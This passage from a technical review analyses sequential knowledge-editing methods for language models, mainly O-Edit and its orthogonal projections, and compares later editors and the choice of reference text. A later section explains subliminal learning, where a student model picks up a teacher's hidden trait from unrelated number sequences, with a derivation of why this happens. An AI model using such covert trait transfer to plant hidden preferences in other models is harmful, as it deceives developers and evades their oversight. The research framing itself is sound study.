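Gradient projection memory, from Gobinda Saha and colleagues (2021), keeps only the main directions, called the core gradient space, and leaves the rest free for new tasks. O-Edit takes its projection rule from the first method and its use of main directions from the second.

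Cai and Cao also needed a substitute for the gradients of past edits, because ROME and MEMIT calculate the change to $W$ with a formula and never compute the gradient for $W$. They use the past weight changes instead. The idea comes from O-LoRA, a 2023 method for training language models on a series of tasks. Its inventors argued that a low-rank weight change spans much the same directions as the gradients that produced it.

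O-Edit differs from orthogonal gradient descent in how it protects implicit knowledge. The latter handles each example separately and scales its directions to length one, so it protects an answer equally whether the network gives it a high probability or one barely above the alternatives. O-Edit sums loss gradients over many texts before choosing directions, so facts that the model already predicts well have hardly any influence on which directions it protects.

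### The algorithm

Cai and Cao edit the second feed-forward matrix $W$ in the eighth layer of Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. In both models, $W$ maps keys of 14,336 numbers to outputs of 4,096 numbers.

Before any editing, Cai and Cao run Wikipedia text through the frozen model and add up the gradients of $W$. From the SVD of the sum, O-Edit keeps only the $u$'s, which are directions in the 4,096-dimensional output space, and protects the first $q$ of them. Cai and Cao increase $q$ with every edit to counteract the edits' accumulating effect. When they combine O-Edit with MEMIT, they add two directions per edit for Mistral-7B and one for Llama3-8B, so $q$ for Mistral-7B rises from 2 at the first edit to 3,000 at the 1,500th.

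O-Edit protects a second set of directions, the output directions of all past edits. Each MEMIT or ROME edit has rank one, so it adds at most one direction to this set.

The directions of past edits and generic-text gradients can overlap. Suppose an earlier edit made the model name a new US president, while the Wikipedia gradient still contains the old one. Cai and Cao give the edit priority by removing from each generic-text direction the part that lies along past edits. For example, let the past edit point along $(1,0)$, the generic-text direction along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the new edit along $(3,4)$. Removing the past direction from the new edit leaves $(0,4)$. Removing $(0.6,0.8)$ from that gives $(-1.92, 1.44)$, which again has a part along the past edit. If the editor first removes the past direction from the generic-text direction, leaving $(0,0.8)$, the second step can't bring that part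 back.

The pseudocode doesn't rescale $(0,0.8)$ to length one after the cut, so the second step removes only 64% of $(0,4)$ and leaves $(0,1.44)$. An exact projection would leave nothing. In general, if a share $c^2$ of a generic-text direction's squared length overlaps with past edits, the pseudocode leaves the same share of the new edit's component along the rest of that direction. The paper's main text gives an exact formula, but if the experiments followed the pseudocode, the protection from generic text was incomplete wherever generic-text directions overlapped with past edits.

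O-Edit and O-Edit+ enforce the conditions differently. O-Edit adds a penalty to the editor's search for the desired output $v_*$. The penalty is 50 times the average cosine between the planned output change $v_*-Wk_*$ and the protected directions of each set. Cai and Cao use cosines because the search could reduce plain inner products to zero by leaving the output unchanged.

O-Edit+ lets MEMIT or ROME calculate a normal edit $\Delta$ and then projects it:

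$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta - UU^T\Delta, \qquad \Delta \leftarrow \Delta - QQ^T\Delta,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the past-edit directions and those of $Q$ are the generic-text directions without the overlap.

O-Edit's penalty weakens as protected directions accumulate. A vector's squared cosines with a set of orthogonal directions add up to at most one, so the average size of $r$ such cosines can't exceed $1/\sqrt r$. The largest possible penalty therefore falls from 50 with one past edit to 1.3 with 1,499. This may be one reason O-Edit falls behind O-Edit+ in long sequences.

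### What the projection does to an edit

A MEMIT edit to one fact has the form $(v_*-Wk_*)\,b^T$, where the vector $b$ depends on the fact's key and on the key covariance $C$. Let $P$ be the projection onto all the protected directions. O-Edit+ turns the edit into

$$(I-P)(v_*-Wk_*)\,b^T .$$

The projection changes what the edit writes but not $b$, so the same inputs still trigger the edit. If another landmark's key received a fifth of the Space Needle edit's shift before the projection, it still receives a fifth of whatever shift remains.

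With the projection, a later edit whose key overlaps with an earlier edit's key still moves the earlier fact's output, but at right angles to the change the earlier edit made, so that change keeps its full size along its own direction. Cai and Cao's claim that the projection keeps the network's output for previous knowledge unchanged is therefore too strong for past edits.

The unwanted shifts also add up more slowly, because they are at right angles to one another. For each edited fact, Cai and Cao measured the length of the output shift that all the other edits cause at its key. After 1,500 edits with MEMIT, some of these shifts were around 2.5 and others exceeded 10. With O-Edit and O-Edit+, nearly all were below 2.5. They also found that the shift each MEMIT edit made at its own key grew over the sequence, because each new edit had to overcome the accumulated effect of the old ones.

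For generic text, the output-side projection is much stricter than orthogonality to the gradient requires. $W$ has about 59 million weights, and an edit is orthogonal to the summed gradient if it meets one condition on all of them together. Blocking a single output direction imposes 14,336 conditions, one for each coordinate of the key. The edit then can't change the output in that direction for any input, including inputs absent from the Wikipedia sample. O-Edit also discards the $v$'s from the SVD, which record the keys that went with each output direction, so it can't protect the Space Needle's city while leaving the same output direction free for an edit about another tower.

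Because O-Edit+ acts on outputs, it can edit the same subject a second time if the new fact needs a different output direction, whereas a method that protects keys exactly cannot. Cai and Cao add that acting on outputs is more practical because the keys are fixed once the editor has chosen the prompt and layer, while the search for $v_*$ can adjust the output.

### Scores after 1,500 edits

The table shows Cai and Cao's results on CounterFact with MEMIT as the base method. The average is the mean of reliability, generality and locality.

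| Method | Mistral-7B, average | Mistral-7B, locality | Llama3-8B, average | Llama3-8B, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| O-Edit | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| O-Edit+ | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| O-Edit+, past-edit directions only | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| O-Edit+, generic-text directions only | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| O-Edit+, overlap not removed | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

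O-Edit+ is a large improvement on MEMIT, but it still changed 72% of the answers to unrelated prompts on Llama3-8B and 47% on Mistral-7B. These prompts aren't closely related to the edited facts. In Cai and Cao's example, the edit changes the religion of Edwin of Northumbria, a medieval king, and the unrelated prompt is about where the band Fine Young Cannibals was founded.

With ROME as the base method, O-Edit+ averaged 0.29 on Mistral-7B and 0.50 on Llama3-8B. On ZsRE with MEMIT, it averaged 0.43 on both models, compared with 0.13 and 0.20 for MEMIT alone.

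Cai and Cao also tested the edited models on social reasoning, passage completion, common-sense questions and school mathematics. After more than 1,000 edits with MEMIT, scores fell close to zero on everything except the common-sense questions, where the models were guessing among five options. Models edited 200 times with O-Edit+ scored close to the unedited ones, and after 1,500 edits they still scored higher than models edited with MEMIT. The researchers attribute this to the orthogonality between the edits and the model's implicit knowledge. But they didn't run these tests with either set of directions alone, so we can't tell from the results which set was responsible.

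### Smaller edits are not enough

Projection makes edits smaller, and smaller edits might do less damage regardless of their direction. To check this, Cai and Cao shrank MEMIT's edits in four other ways until the total change to $W$ was about as large as with O-Edit+. They used fewer training steps to find $v_*$, set random entries of each edit to zero, projected out randomly chosen directions, or multiplied each edit by a constant below one.

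All four failed, averaging between 0.11 and 0.13 after 1,500 edits on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.52 for O-Edit+. The size of the total change was 355 to 367 for the four, 361 for O-Edit+ and 681 for plain MEMIT. On Llama3-8B, the four averaged between 0.12 and 0.21.

The choice of directions must matter, because weak individual edits can't explain the damage to the models. Matching the total may be unfair to individual edits, since those that point the same way add up quickly. Each must then be very small to keep the total down, and may be too weak to change its own fact. But weak edits would leave unrelated answers alone, and locality on Mistral-7B was only 0.04 to 0.09 with the four methods, which indicates severe damage. The control compares random directions with both of O-Edit+'s sets together, so it doesn't show which set is responsible.

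### Most of the gain comes from separating the edits

The versions that use only one set of directions are better evidence on that question. On Mistral-7B, the past-edit directions alone raise the average by 0.36, and adding the generic-text directions raises it by another 0.06. On Llama3-8B, the two gains are 0.37 and 0.03. By this count, separating the edits from one another accounts for around nine-tenths of the improvement.

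The order of the count matters, because the generic-text directions alone raise the average by 0.22 and 0.25, so they clearly have an effect that random directions don't. But the past-edit directions have much of the same effect, plausibly because edits tend to share certain output directions. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) derives such an effect for a different kind of editing method. When the update vectors have a common average direction, even unrelated edits interfere along it, and the interference builds up over the sequence. Subtracting the average removes this interference. If the leading directions of the Wikipedia gradient coincide with this common direction, projecting them out would help by separating the edits, even if those directions held no information about particular facts.

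Locality was higher when edits were kept orthogonal to the past-edit directions alone than to the generic-text directions alone, by 0.46 to 0.24 on Mistral-7B and by 0.25 to 0.22 on Llama3-8B. This also suggests that the Wikipedia gradient doesn't mark the model's existing beliefs, because if it did, the generic-text directions should protect unrelated answers better. The past-edit directions come only from the edits, and they probably help unrelated facts by stopping the edits from piling up in the same few directions.

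On both models, using both sets of directions without removing their overlap gave a lower average than using the past-edit directions alone. This fits the graph-paper example, in which the second projection restored part of the edit that the first had removed.

The strongest evidence for generic text comes from varying the number of directions. Cai and Cao tried several values, and the version with past-edit directions only supplies the value for zero:

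| Generic-text directions per edit | Mistral-7B, average | Mistral-7B, locality | Llama3-8B, average | Llama3-8B, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | not tested | not tested | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 2.5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | not tested | not tested |

Locality mostly rose with the number of directions, by up to 0.10 on Mistral-7B and 0.05 on Llama3-8B. The evidence for a better average is weaker, since on Mistral-7B generic text raised it at one of three settings and lowered it slightly at the other two. At 2.5 directions per edit, generality fell to 0.23, from 0.37 with no directions.

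Locality could also have risen simply because removing more directions leaves a smaller edit. A direct test would keep the past-edit directions and replace the generic-text ones with an equal number of random directions. Cai and Cao's comparison of corpora, which includes gradients on random characters, comes closest to this test.

### Running out of directions

An output space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 orthogonal directions, and O-Edit+ reserves them quickly. At edit number $t$, it reserves $2t$ generic-text directions in Mistral-7B and $t$ in Llama3-8B, plus up to $t-1$ past-edit directions in each model.

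| Edit number | Reserved, Mistral-7B | Left | Reserved, Llama3-8B | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,499 | 2,597 | 999 | 3,097 |
| 1,000 | 2,999 | 1,097 | 1,999 | 2,097 |
| 1,500 | 4,096 (sets total 4,499) | 0 | 2,999 | 1,097 |

These are upper limits, because an edit whose output change lies within the earlier directions adds no new one. If every output change adds a new direction, the reserved directions fill the whole space at edit 1,366 on Mistral-7B, and exact projection would then reduce every further edit to zero. Cai and Cao discuss a similar limit but count only the generic-text directions, which would reach 4,096 after 2,048 edits. They suggest capping $q$ for longer sequences of edits.

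We can't tell from the reported scores whether the last 135 of the 1,500 edits wrote nothing. If they did, reliability would drop by at most 9 percentage points, and the reported 0.61 could include that loss. The shortcut in the pseudocode may also have kept these edits from vanishing.

Edits lose much of their strength well before the space is full. With 1,097 directions left, an edit that changes the output in a random direction keeps about 52% of its length. O-Edit+ doesn't search for a new $v_*$ after the projection, so nothing makes up for the loss. Reliability fell from 0.89 after 200 edits to 0.61 after 1,500 on Mistral-7B, and from 0.88 to 0.79 on Llama3-8B, where O-Edit+ reserves fewer directions. Other effects, such as interference between the edits, probably contributed too.

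In *Relaxing the Constraints*, Chen, Xu and colleagues argue that strict orthogonal projection restricts updates too much, and that generalisation and overall performance deteriorate as edits accumulate. They propose a looser projection that takes account of importance.

The number of protected directions also affects what can be inferred from them. At the first edit to Mistral-7B, O-Edit+ protects two generic-text directions out of 4,096, so the edit can disturb any belief that depends on the others. By the 1,500th edit, it protects 3,000. On average, 3,000 random directions would contain 73% of the squared length of any given vector. Late in the sequence, an unrelated fact would therefore be fairly well protected even if the Wikipedia gradient contained no information about it.

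### How reliable are the numbers?

Cai and Cao report no repeated runs or error bars. With 1,500 test prompts, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013 from the choice of prompts alone. The gains of 0.36 and 0.37 from separating the edits are far too large to be explained by that variation. The 0.03 that generic text adds on Llama3-8B could be due to chance, especially since the choice and order of the edits could add further variation.

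One result at 200 edits suggests that such variation is large. On Llama3-8B, O-Edit+ had a locality of 0.76 with one generic-text direction per edit, but only 0.61 with half as many and 0.66 with twice as many. A peak between two such similar settings has no obvious cause. The scores used to choose the number of directions also appear in the main results, so Cai and Cao apparently picked the setting on the same edits they used for testing, which would favour O-Edit+ somewhat.

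Some of the numbers look wrong. MEMIT's reliability, generality and locality differ by up to 0.19 between Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B at 200 edits, but by at most 0.01 at 500, 1,000 and 1,500 edits. PRUNE, a competing method that limits the largest singular values of the accumulated edits, has the same twelve scores on ZsRE as on CounterFact when used with MEMIT on Mistral-7B. These are most likely copying errors in the tables.

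MEMIT clearly does collapse. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 single edits to Llama3-8B, and both MEMIT and ROME scored zero on reliability, generality and locality.

### Later orthogonal editors

Later methods have kept edits orthogonal to one another but mostly dropped the gradient on generic text. The clearest case is DeltaEdit, from Cao and colleagues, a group that appears to include both of O-Edit's inventors. Its orthogonality constraint uses only the output directions of past edits. DeltaEdit measures how much the accumulated edits already shift the output for the new key, and applies the constraint only if that shift exceeds a threshold. Cao and colleagues report a 16.8% gain over the strongest competing method.

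*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the projection on the input side instead, drawing directly on orthogonal gradient descent and gradient projection memory. The method trains the edited matrix by gradient descent and removes the input directions of earlier updates from each gradient. A new update then does not change the matrix's output for an input that lies entirely within those directions.

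Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, also project on the input side. They collect keys from text, typically for 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia, and find the directions in which these keys have almost no component. Edits may respond only to those directions. After each edit, EvoEdit removes the new key's direction from the allowed set so that later edits don't respond to it either. EvoEdit uses the Wikipedia text to identify common inputs, as ROME does. It never calculates a loss on that text. Lyu and colleagues tested up to 10,000 edits and give a range for each score.

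Xu and colleagues' method, MOSE, is orthogonal in a different sense. It multiplies $W$ by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates or reflects the layer's outputs without changing their lengths. It uses the $R$ that best fits the new facts while changing the outputs for a sample of existing keys as little as possible. This preserves the overall size of $W$ and the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, a ratio that tends to grow when an editor keeps adding updates. After 4,000 edits to Llama3-8B on CounterFact, MOSE had a reliability of 0.99 and a locality of 0.90.

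Xu and colleagues attribute this success to the stable size and ratio of the matrix. Those two properties can't explain it alone, because a random rotation would preserve both but scramble every output of the layer. The term that keeps existing outputs in place must also matter. Xu and colleagues don't cite O-Edit or include it among the six methods they compare with MOSE.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, cite O-Edit in passing but don't test it. Their method, ORE, leaves the weights frozen and trains a small added component that changes the model's hidden states. They first showed that similar edits interfere with one another. MEMIT succeeded on 86% of a varied set of edits to Llama3-8B, but on only 56% of a set whose statements all had the form "The capital of [country] is [city]", half in French and half in Chinese. To find what such statements share,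 they ran 2,000 unrelated statements of similar form through the model and took the four main directions of the hidden states. ORE removes these directions from every edit.

ORE therefore protects 4 directions, while O-Edit+ eventually protects thousands, and it finds them with forward passes alone. In a test with 1,000 ZsRE edits, adding the orthogonality term to ORE raised the edits' success rate from 93.3% to 95.5%. The score on unrelated questions hardly changed, going from 29.2% to 29.0%. ZsRE's unrelated questions are not very sensitive to damage, but the result agrees with O-Edit's ablation, in which removing directions that edits share also helped the edits more than it protected the model's other knowledge.

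## Which text should stand for what the model knows?

O-Edit takes its gradients from Wikipedia, but gradients can be computed on any text. Cai and Cao compared four sources of text and kept everything else in O-Edit+ the same. The sources were Wikipedia, 100,000 unrelated CounterFact prompts, the facts Meng and colleagues had used to study where a model stores knowledge, and 100,000 strings of random characters. The table gives the scores after 1,500 edits with MEMIT as the base method. The last row is the version that protects only the directions of past edits.

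| Source of the gradient | Mistral-7B, average | Mistral-7B, locality | Llama3-8B, average | Llama3-8B, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Unrelated CounterFact prompts | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Facts used by Meng and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Random characters | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| No generic text | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

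Random characters didn't help on Mistral-7B and made results worse on Llama3-8B. This partly answers the objection that generic text helps only because removing more directions leaves smaller edits. O-Edit+ removed just as many directions with random characters, but locality didn't rise. The control is imperfect because a model's errors on random characters concentrate in different output directions from its errors on Wikipedia text, and removing those directions may shorten an edit less.

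The three meaningful sources differ little. On Llama3-8B, their averages are within 0.02 of one another, which could be due to chance. Cai and Cao also appear to have chosen the number of protected directions with Wikipedia as the source, which favours Wikipedia. On Mistral-7B, halving that number lowered the average by 0.08, slightly more than replacing Wikipedia with random characters did.

Cai and Cao treat the ranking as evidence that a model's implicit knowledge is embedded in its pre-training data. A model obviously has to learn its facts from somewhere, but the comparison doesn't test this claim, because the summed gradient shows what a model has yet to learn from a text rather than what it has already learned. This may be why the facts from Meng and colleagues had little effect, since even GPT-2 XL completes those statements correctly.

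CounterFact consists of encyclopedic facts, so Wikipedia could have come first because it resembles the test rather than because it resembles the training data. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a model with public training data and tests of something other than encyclopedic facts.

### Wikipedia against the real training data

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, ran such a test, but with keys instead of gradients. They used two editors, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, that need generic text only to compute the key covariance $C$. AlphaEdit, a 2025 method, lets an edit respond only to key directions that are nearly absent from the text.

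One of the models Kwon and colleagues used was OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, whose pre-training data is public. The data is 95.4% web pages, 2.1% code, 2.1% scientific papers, 0.6% mathematics and 0.1% Wikipedia. They computed $C$ from 100,000 tokens of each part and averaged the results, weighted by those proportions.

They also had the model generate its own text. Each of 100,000 passages started with one token picked at random from the vocabulary and continued for up to 256 more, each sampled from the model's predicted probabilities. This takes about two hours per model and requires no outside data.

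The next table shows OLMo-2 after MEMIT made 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch. GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval programming, and MMLU general knowledge. Edit success is the share of tokens in the new answers that the edited model predicts correctly. Specificity is a score for neighbouring facts that the edits should not change.

| Source of $C$ | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU | Edit success | Specificity |
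|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Unedited model) | 77.3% | 39.0% | 59.2% | | |
| Wikipedia | 35.2% | 14.0% | 52.7% | 83.0% | 48.1% |
| Pre-training mixture | 48.5% | 23.8% | 55.2% | 78.7% | 45.5% |
| The model's own text | 48.3% | 26.8% | 54.8% | 76.7% | 42.9% |

When $C$ was computed from Wikipedia, the edited model lost more than half of its mathematical ability but only about a tenth of its general knowledge. Kwon and colleagues explain that Wikipedia contains little mathematics or code, so $C$ hardly protects the keys that those tasks use. Using the real training mixture preserved 13 more points on GSM8K than Wikipedia did, and text generated by the model itself worked equally well.

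The programming result fits this explanation less well. When Kwon and colleagues took $C$ from the Dolma collection's copy of Wikipedia instead, the HumanEval score rose from 14.0% to 23.2%, almost as high as with the full mixture. The code in the mixture therefore can't be the main reason the mixture did better than the first Wikipedia copy. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the two Wikipedia scores correspond to 23 and 38 correct programs. The mathematics result is more convincing, because GSM8K rose only to 37.8% with the second copy.

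Weaker edits may also explain part of the improvement on OLMo-2, since fewer edits succeeded with the other two sources. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.5% on GSM8K with its own text and 4.0% with Wikipedia. Weaker edits can't explain that difference, because slightly more edits succeeded with the model's own text (93.0% against 91.6%).

Alibaba's Qwen3-8B showed the largest gap. After AlphaEdit made 20,000 edits in one batch, the model scored 79.9% on GSM8K when $C$ came from its own text and 10.9% when it came from Wikipedia, compared with 88.2% before editing. Many of those edits failed, however. With the model's own text, edit success was 72.8% for a batch of 5,000 and 47.4% for a batch of 10,000, while GSM8K scores rose slightly as the batches grew, probably because each edit became weaker. With Wikipedia, edit success also fell, to 38.8% at 20,000 edits, but the model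 still lost most of its GSM8K accuracy, so the source of $C$ clearly matters for this model. For OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1, the source changed GSM8K scores by at most one point after the same number of AlphaEdit edits.

### Skills or facts

Kwon and colleagues describe the model's own text as better on average without a cost in editing quality. Their results on neighbouring facts show a cost. The table gives the scores after AlphaEdit made 5,000 edits one after another:

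| Model | GSM8K, Wikipedia | GSM8K, own text | Specificity, Wikipedia | Specificity, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 73.9% | 75.6% | 60.5% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.4% | 68.9% | 53.6% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.2% | 56.5% | 57.3% | 36.9% |

Using Wikipedia text protected neighbouring facts better in all three models, by 10 to 20 points. On OLMo-2 and Qwen3, more edits succeeded with the model's own text, which could explain the difference, because stronger edits may disturb neighbouring facts more. But on Llama 3.1, fewer edits succeeded with the model's own text (78.4% against 82.9% with Wikipedia), and specificity was still lower. There are exceptions with MEMIT. For example, after 2,000 edits in one batch on Llama 3.1, specificity was 37.4% with the model's own text and 35.9% with Wikipedia.

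This trade-off is plausible because code and mathematics in the sample take up weight in the key covariance that would otherwise go to the keys of people and places. Wikipedia alone is therefore a poor choice for an editor who wants to keep a model's skills, but it was usually the better of these two sources for keeping encyclopedic facts, the implicit knowledge that O-Edit was designed to protect.

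### Does later training change the right text?

After pre-training, developers usually train a model further on example answers, and then on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. Kwon and colleagues argue that this post-training changes the internal states a model typically produces, so even its real pre-training data no longer represents the model. A model's own text would represent it better because the model writes that text after all its training.

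As evidence, they computed OLMo-2's average loss on each of several thousand documents and plotted the distribution for each source. The losses are much lower on post-training text than on pre-training text. The distribution for the model's own text is close to the one for post-training text, while those for Wikipedia, web pages and mathematics are three to four times further away by Jensen–Shannon distance.

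Similar losses don't imply similar keys, though. A model's own text has low loss because the model generated it, and post-training text has low loss because the model was trained on it. Two sources could therefore have similar losses but no topics in common. Kwon and colleagues cite a bound under which two sources must have similar key covariances if the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their distributions over whole texts is small. Reducing each text to a single loss can shrink this divergence but can't increase it, so a small divergence between losses doesn't guarantee similar keys.

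The editing results give the explanation only weak support. If post-training mattered a great deal, the model's own text should clearly outperform the pre-training mixture on OLMo-2. On GSM8K, the two were within half a point after 1,000 and 2,000 edits. The model's own text was ahead by 2.6 points after 3,000 edits, and the mixture was ahead by 2.1 after 5,000. A more direct test would compute $C$ from the post-training text. That text is public for OLMo-2, and Kwon and colleagues used it to measure losses, but they didn't include it among the sources they compared for editing.

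Post-training did affect how to collect a model's own text. When OLMo-2 started from only the usual beginning-of-text marker, more than half of its passages opened with the marker for an assistant's reply, and most continued as answers to imaginary requests. With a random first token, the most common opening appeared in only 0.66% of passages, and the passages now included database queries, quiz questions, French prose and sports news.

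A random first token also raised the preserved-skills score, averaged over four edit counts, from 0.544 to 0.607. Longer random openings did worse, falling to 0.565 with four tokens, perhaps because nonsense leads the model into unusual text. The ranking changes with the number of edits, and the marker alone did better than one random token at 1,000 edits, so the best opening remains uncertain.

### Why the text's next words don't matter to these editors

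For MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a text matters only through its keys. Kwon and colleagues prove a related result that explains why adding output gradients would not change a ROME-style edit. Suppose an editor measures the damage from a change $\Delta$ with K-FAC, using both the key covariance $C$ and the matrix $S$ of output gradients. The editor looks for the least damaging change that makes every edit exactly:

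$$\text{minimise } \operatorname{tr}(S\,\Delta\,C\,\Delta^T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta K_E = R,$$

where the columns of $K_E$ are the edited keys and those of $R$ are the output changes they need. The solution is

$$\Delta^* = R\,(K_E^TC^{-1}K_E)^{-1}K_E^TC^{-1},$$

and $S$ does not appear in it. For a single edit, this is ROME's formula.

To see why, take any other change that also makes the edits. It can be written as $\Delta^*+D$, where $DK_E=0$ because both changes produce the same outputs for the edited keys. The damage from $\Delta^*+D$ has three parts: the damage from $\Delta^*$, the damage from $D$, which can't be negative, and the cross term $2\operatorname{tr}(S\,\Delta^*C\,D^T)$. In the cross term, $C$ cancels $C^{-1}$ and leaves

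$$\Delta^*C\,D^T = R\,(K_E^TC^{-1}K_E)^{-1}(DK_E)^T = 0.$$

Adding $D$ therefore never reduces the damage, whatever $S$ is. The condition already fixes what the edit writes for its own keys, and the only remaining choice is how much of that it also writes for other keys, which depends on $C$.

The proof needs the required output change to be fixed in advance. Suppose the editor may fall short of it, at the price of a squared error, and still measures damage with both matrices. For one edit with key $k_*$, let $\kappa = k_*^TC^{-1}k_*$. The best edit is then ROME's, multiplied in each main direction of $S$ by

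$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+s},$$

where $s$ is the size of $S$ in that direction. The edit shrinks most where the model's predictions are most sensitive. MEMIT also allows the edit to fall short, but it uses the same $\lambda$ for every output direction, so it ignores $S$ too.

Output gradients can also affect the choice of $v_*$, since many different outputs might make a model answer "Paris". O-Edit changes that choice through its penalty, and O-Edit+ changes the output afterwards. The proposition therefore shows only that ROME-style formulas have no term for O-Edit's gradients once the editor has chosen an output, not that the gradients are useless.

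### What a model's own text carries

Text sampled from a model's own probabilities reflects the model's beliefs, whether or not they are true. If the model gives "London" a 99% probability where every encyclopedia has "Paris", "London" will appear there in 99% of its samples. The keys in that text come from sentences the model tends to produce, so in principle an editor can use them to preserve mistaken beliefs as well as correct ones, which is what locality rewards.

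However, a model's own text is a sample of what it tends to say, so it can miss hidden knowledge, which is implicit knowledge that the model doesn't express. For example, Gemma 2 9B's own text about the maker of the Volvo B58 would repeat "BMW" and hardly ever contain the right answer, even though the probe ranked it first.

The model's own text would also be useless for O-Edit's summed gradient. The model has nothing to learn from that text, so the gradients would cancel, leaving only sampling noise. Squared gradients don't cancel, so the text is still well suited to measuring how sensitive the model's predictions are.

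A second model can learn from such text, and sometimes it learns far more than the words seem to contain. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they prompted a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982", and trained a "student" model on the numbers, which never mentioned cats. The student sometimes picked up the obsession and gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal. The effect was reliable with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in two smaller open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

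A short calculation gives one set of conditions under which a trait must pass through unrelated text. Let teacher and student start from the same weights $w_0$. The teacher takes a small training step that reduces some loss $L_{\text{trait}}$, such as the loss on sentences in praise of cats. Its weights become $w_0+\epsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta=-\nabla L_{\text{trait}}$. The student then takes one small training step towards the teacher's predictions on any other text. By the formulas for curvature given earlier, the student's average step is approximately

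$$\eta\,\epsilon\,G\,\Delta,$$

where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix on that other text. To first order, this changes the student's loss on the trait by

$$\nabla L_{\text{trait}}\cdot(\eta\,\epsilon\,G\Delta) = -\eta\,\epsilon\,\Delta^TG\,\Delta \;\le\; 0.$$

The result can't be positive, because $G$ is an average of squares. So whatever the text is about, the student either moves towards the trait or, to first order, doesn't move with respect to it.

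A model with two weights shows how this works. Let the score for liking cats be $w_1+2w_2$, and let the model's number predictions depend on $w_1+w_2$. The teacher raises its cat score by moving along $(1,2)$, which also raises $w_1+w_2$ by 3. The student trains only on the teacher's numbers. To match them, it moves along $(1,1)$, which also raises its cat score. If the number predictions had depended on $2w_1-w_2$ instead, the teacher's step would not have changed them, and training on them would not have changed the student's weights.

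The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. If the student instead started where its cat score was $w_1-2w_2$, moving along $(1,1)$ would lower the score. The student would also differ from the teacher in many ways unrelated to cats, and most of its training step would go towards removing those differences.

Even with shared weights, the guarantee covers only small steps and doesn't establish how large the transfer is, which could be close to zero. The teacher in the experiment above was given a prompt about cats, but its weights were unchanged, so the calculation applies only to the extent that the prompt acted like a small weight change. The calculation also assumes that the student can move all its weights freely, but developers often use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank addition to them. This removes part of the student's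 step, which can reverse the sign of the transfer.

The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning entirely to LoRA fine-tuning. The paper notes that OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains a model, so the most reliable cases are the hardest to explain. If the title is right, subliminal learning is better evidence about LoRA than about model-written text in general.

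In either case, the calculation doesn't explain why a model's own text works in *Moir*. There the same model, with the same weights, writes and reads the text, so training would have no difference to transfer, and Kwon and colleagues don't train on the text anyway. The text probably works because it contains code and mathematics. The calculation is still relevant to gradients on ordinary text, because it shows that directions that matter for predicting one kind of text can also matter for an unrelated trait, as long as both depend on the same weights.

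### How much text is enough?

ROME and MEMIT need a minimum amount of text because both invert a matrix built from keys. Each key contributes a rank-one matrix to the sum. Gupta and colleagues point out that the sum is invertible only if there are as many linearly independent keys as a key has coordinates. That is 6,400 keys for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J, including the edited key.

Editing at this minimum worked badly, probably because a barely sufficient sample contains very little of some directions by chance. Inverting the matrix then puts much of the edit's weight on those directions, as if changing them were safe. Twice the minimum was enough for GPT-J to match the results from 44 million tokens. Llama 2 7B needed up to ten times the minimum with MEMIT. For small batches of edits, its matrix sometimes had no inverse at low multiples of the minimum, which suggests that many of its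 keys were nearly identical. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by adding a small constant term to the matrix.

A method that only has to find the most important directions can work with less text. CrispEdit projects edits away from directions of high curvature, which doesn't require inverting the curvature matrix. Ikram and colleagues used it to make 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, estimating the curvature from samples of between 10 and 100,000 items. The model kept its general abilities well with as few as 100 items. The same kind of training with no sample, and therefore no projection, damaged those abilities badly.

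Gupta and colleagues measured the edits and their neighbouring facts but not skills such as mathematics, while Ikram and colleagues measured general abilities. Neither result shows that a small sample protects rare facts.

Using more text also can't make up for a poor choice of source. Kwon and colleagues used about 55 million tokens of Wikipedia but only 100,000 tokens from each part of the pre-training mixture, and the mixture still preserved OLMo-2's mathematics better. A larger sample of Wikipedia only gives a more accurate estimate of which directions are common in Wikipedia.

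A hundred passages can mention only a tiny fraction of the facts in a model with 8 billion weights. If such a small sample protects the model's abilities, it must do so mainly through directions that many texts share. The passages protect an unmentioned fact only to the extent that it depends on those shared directions.

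## Do the directions found on generic text cover single facts?

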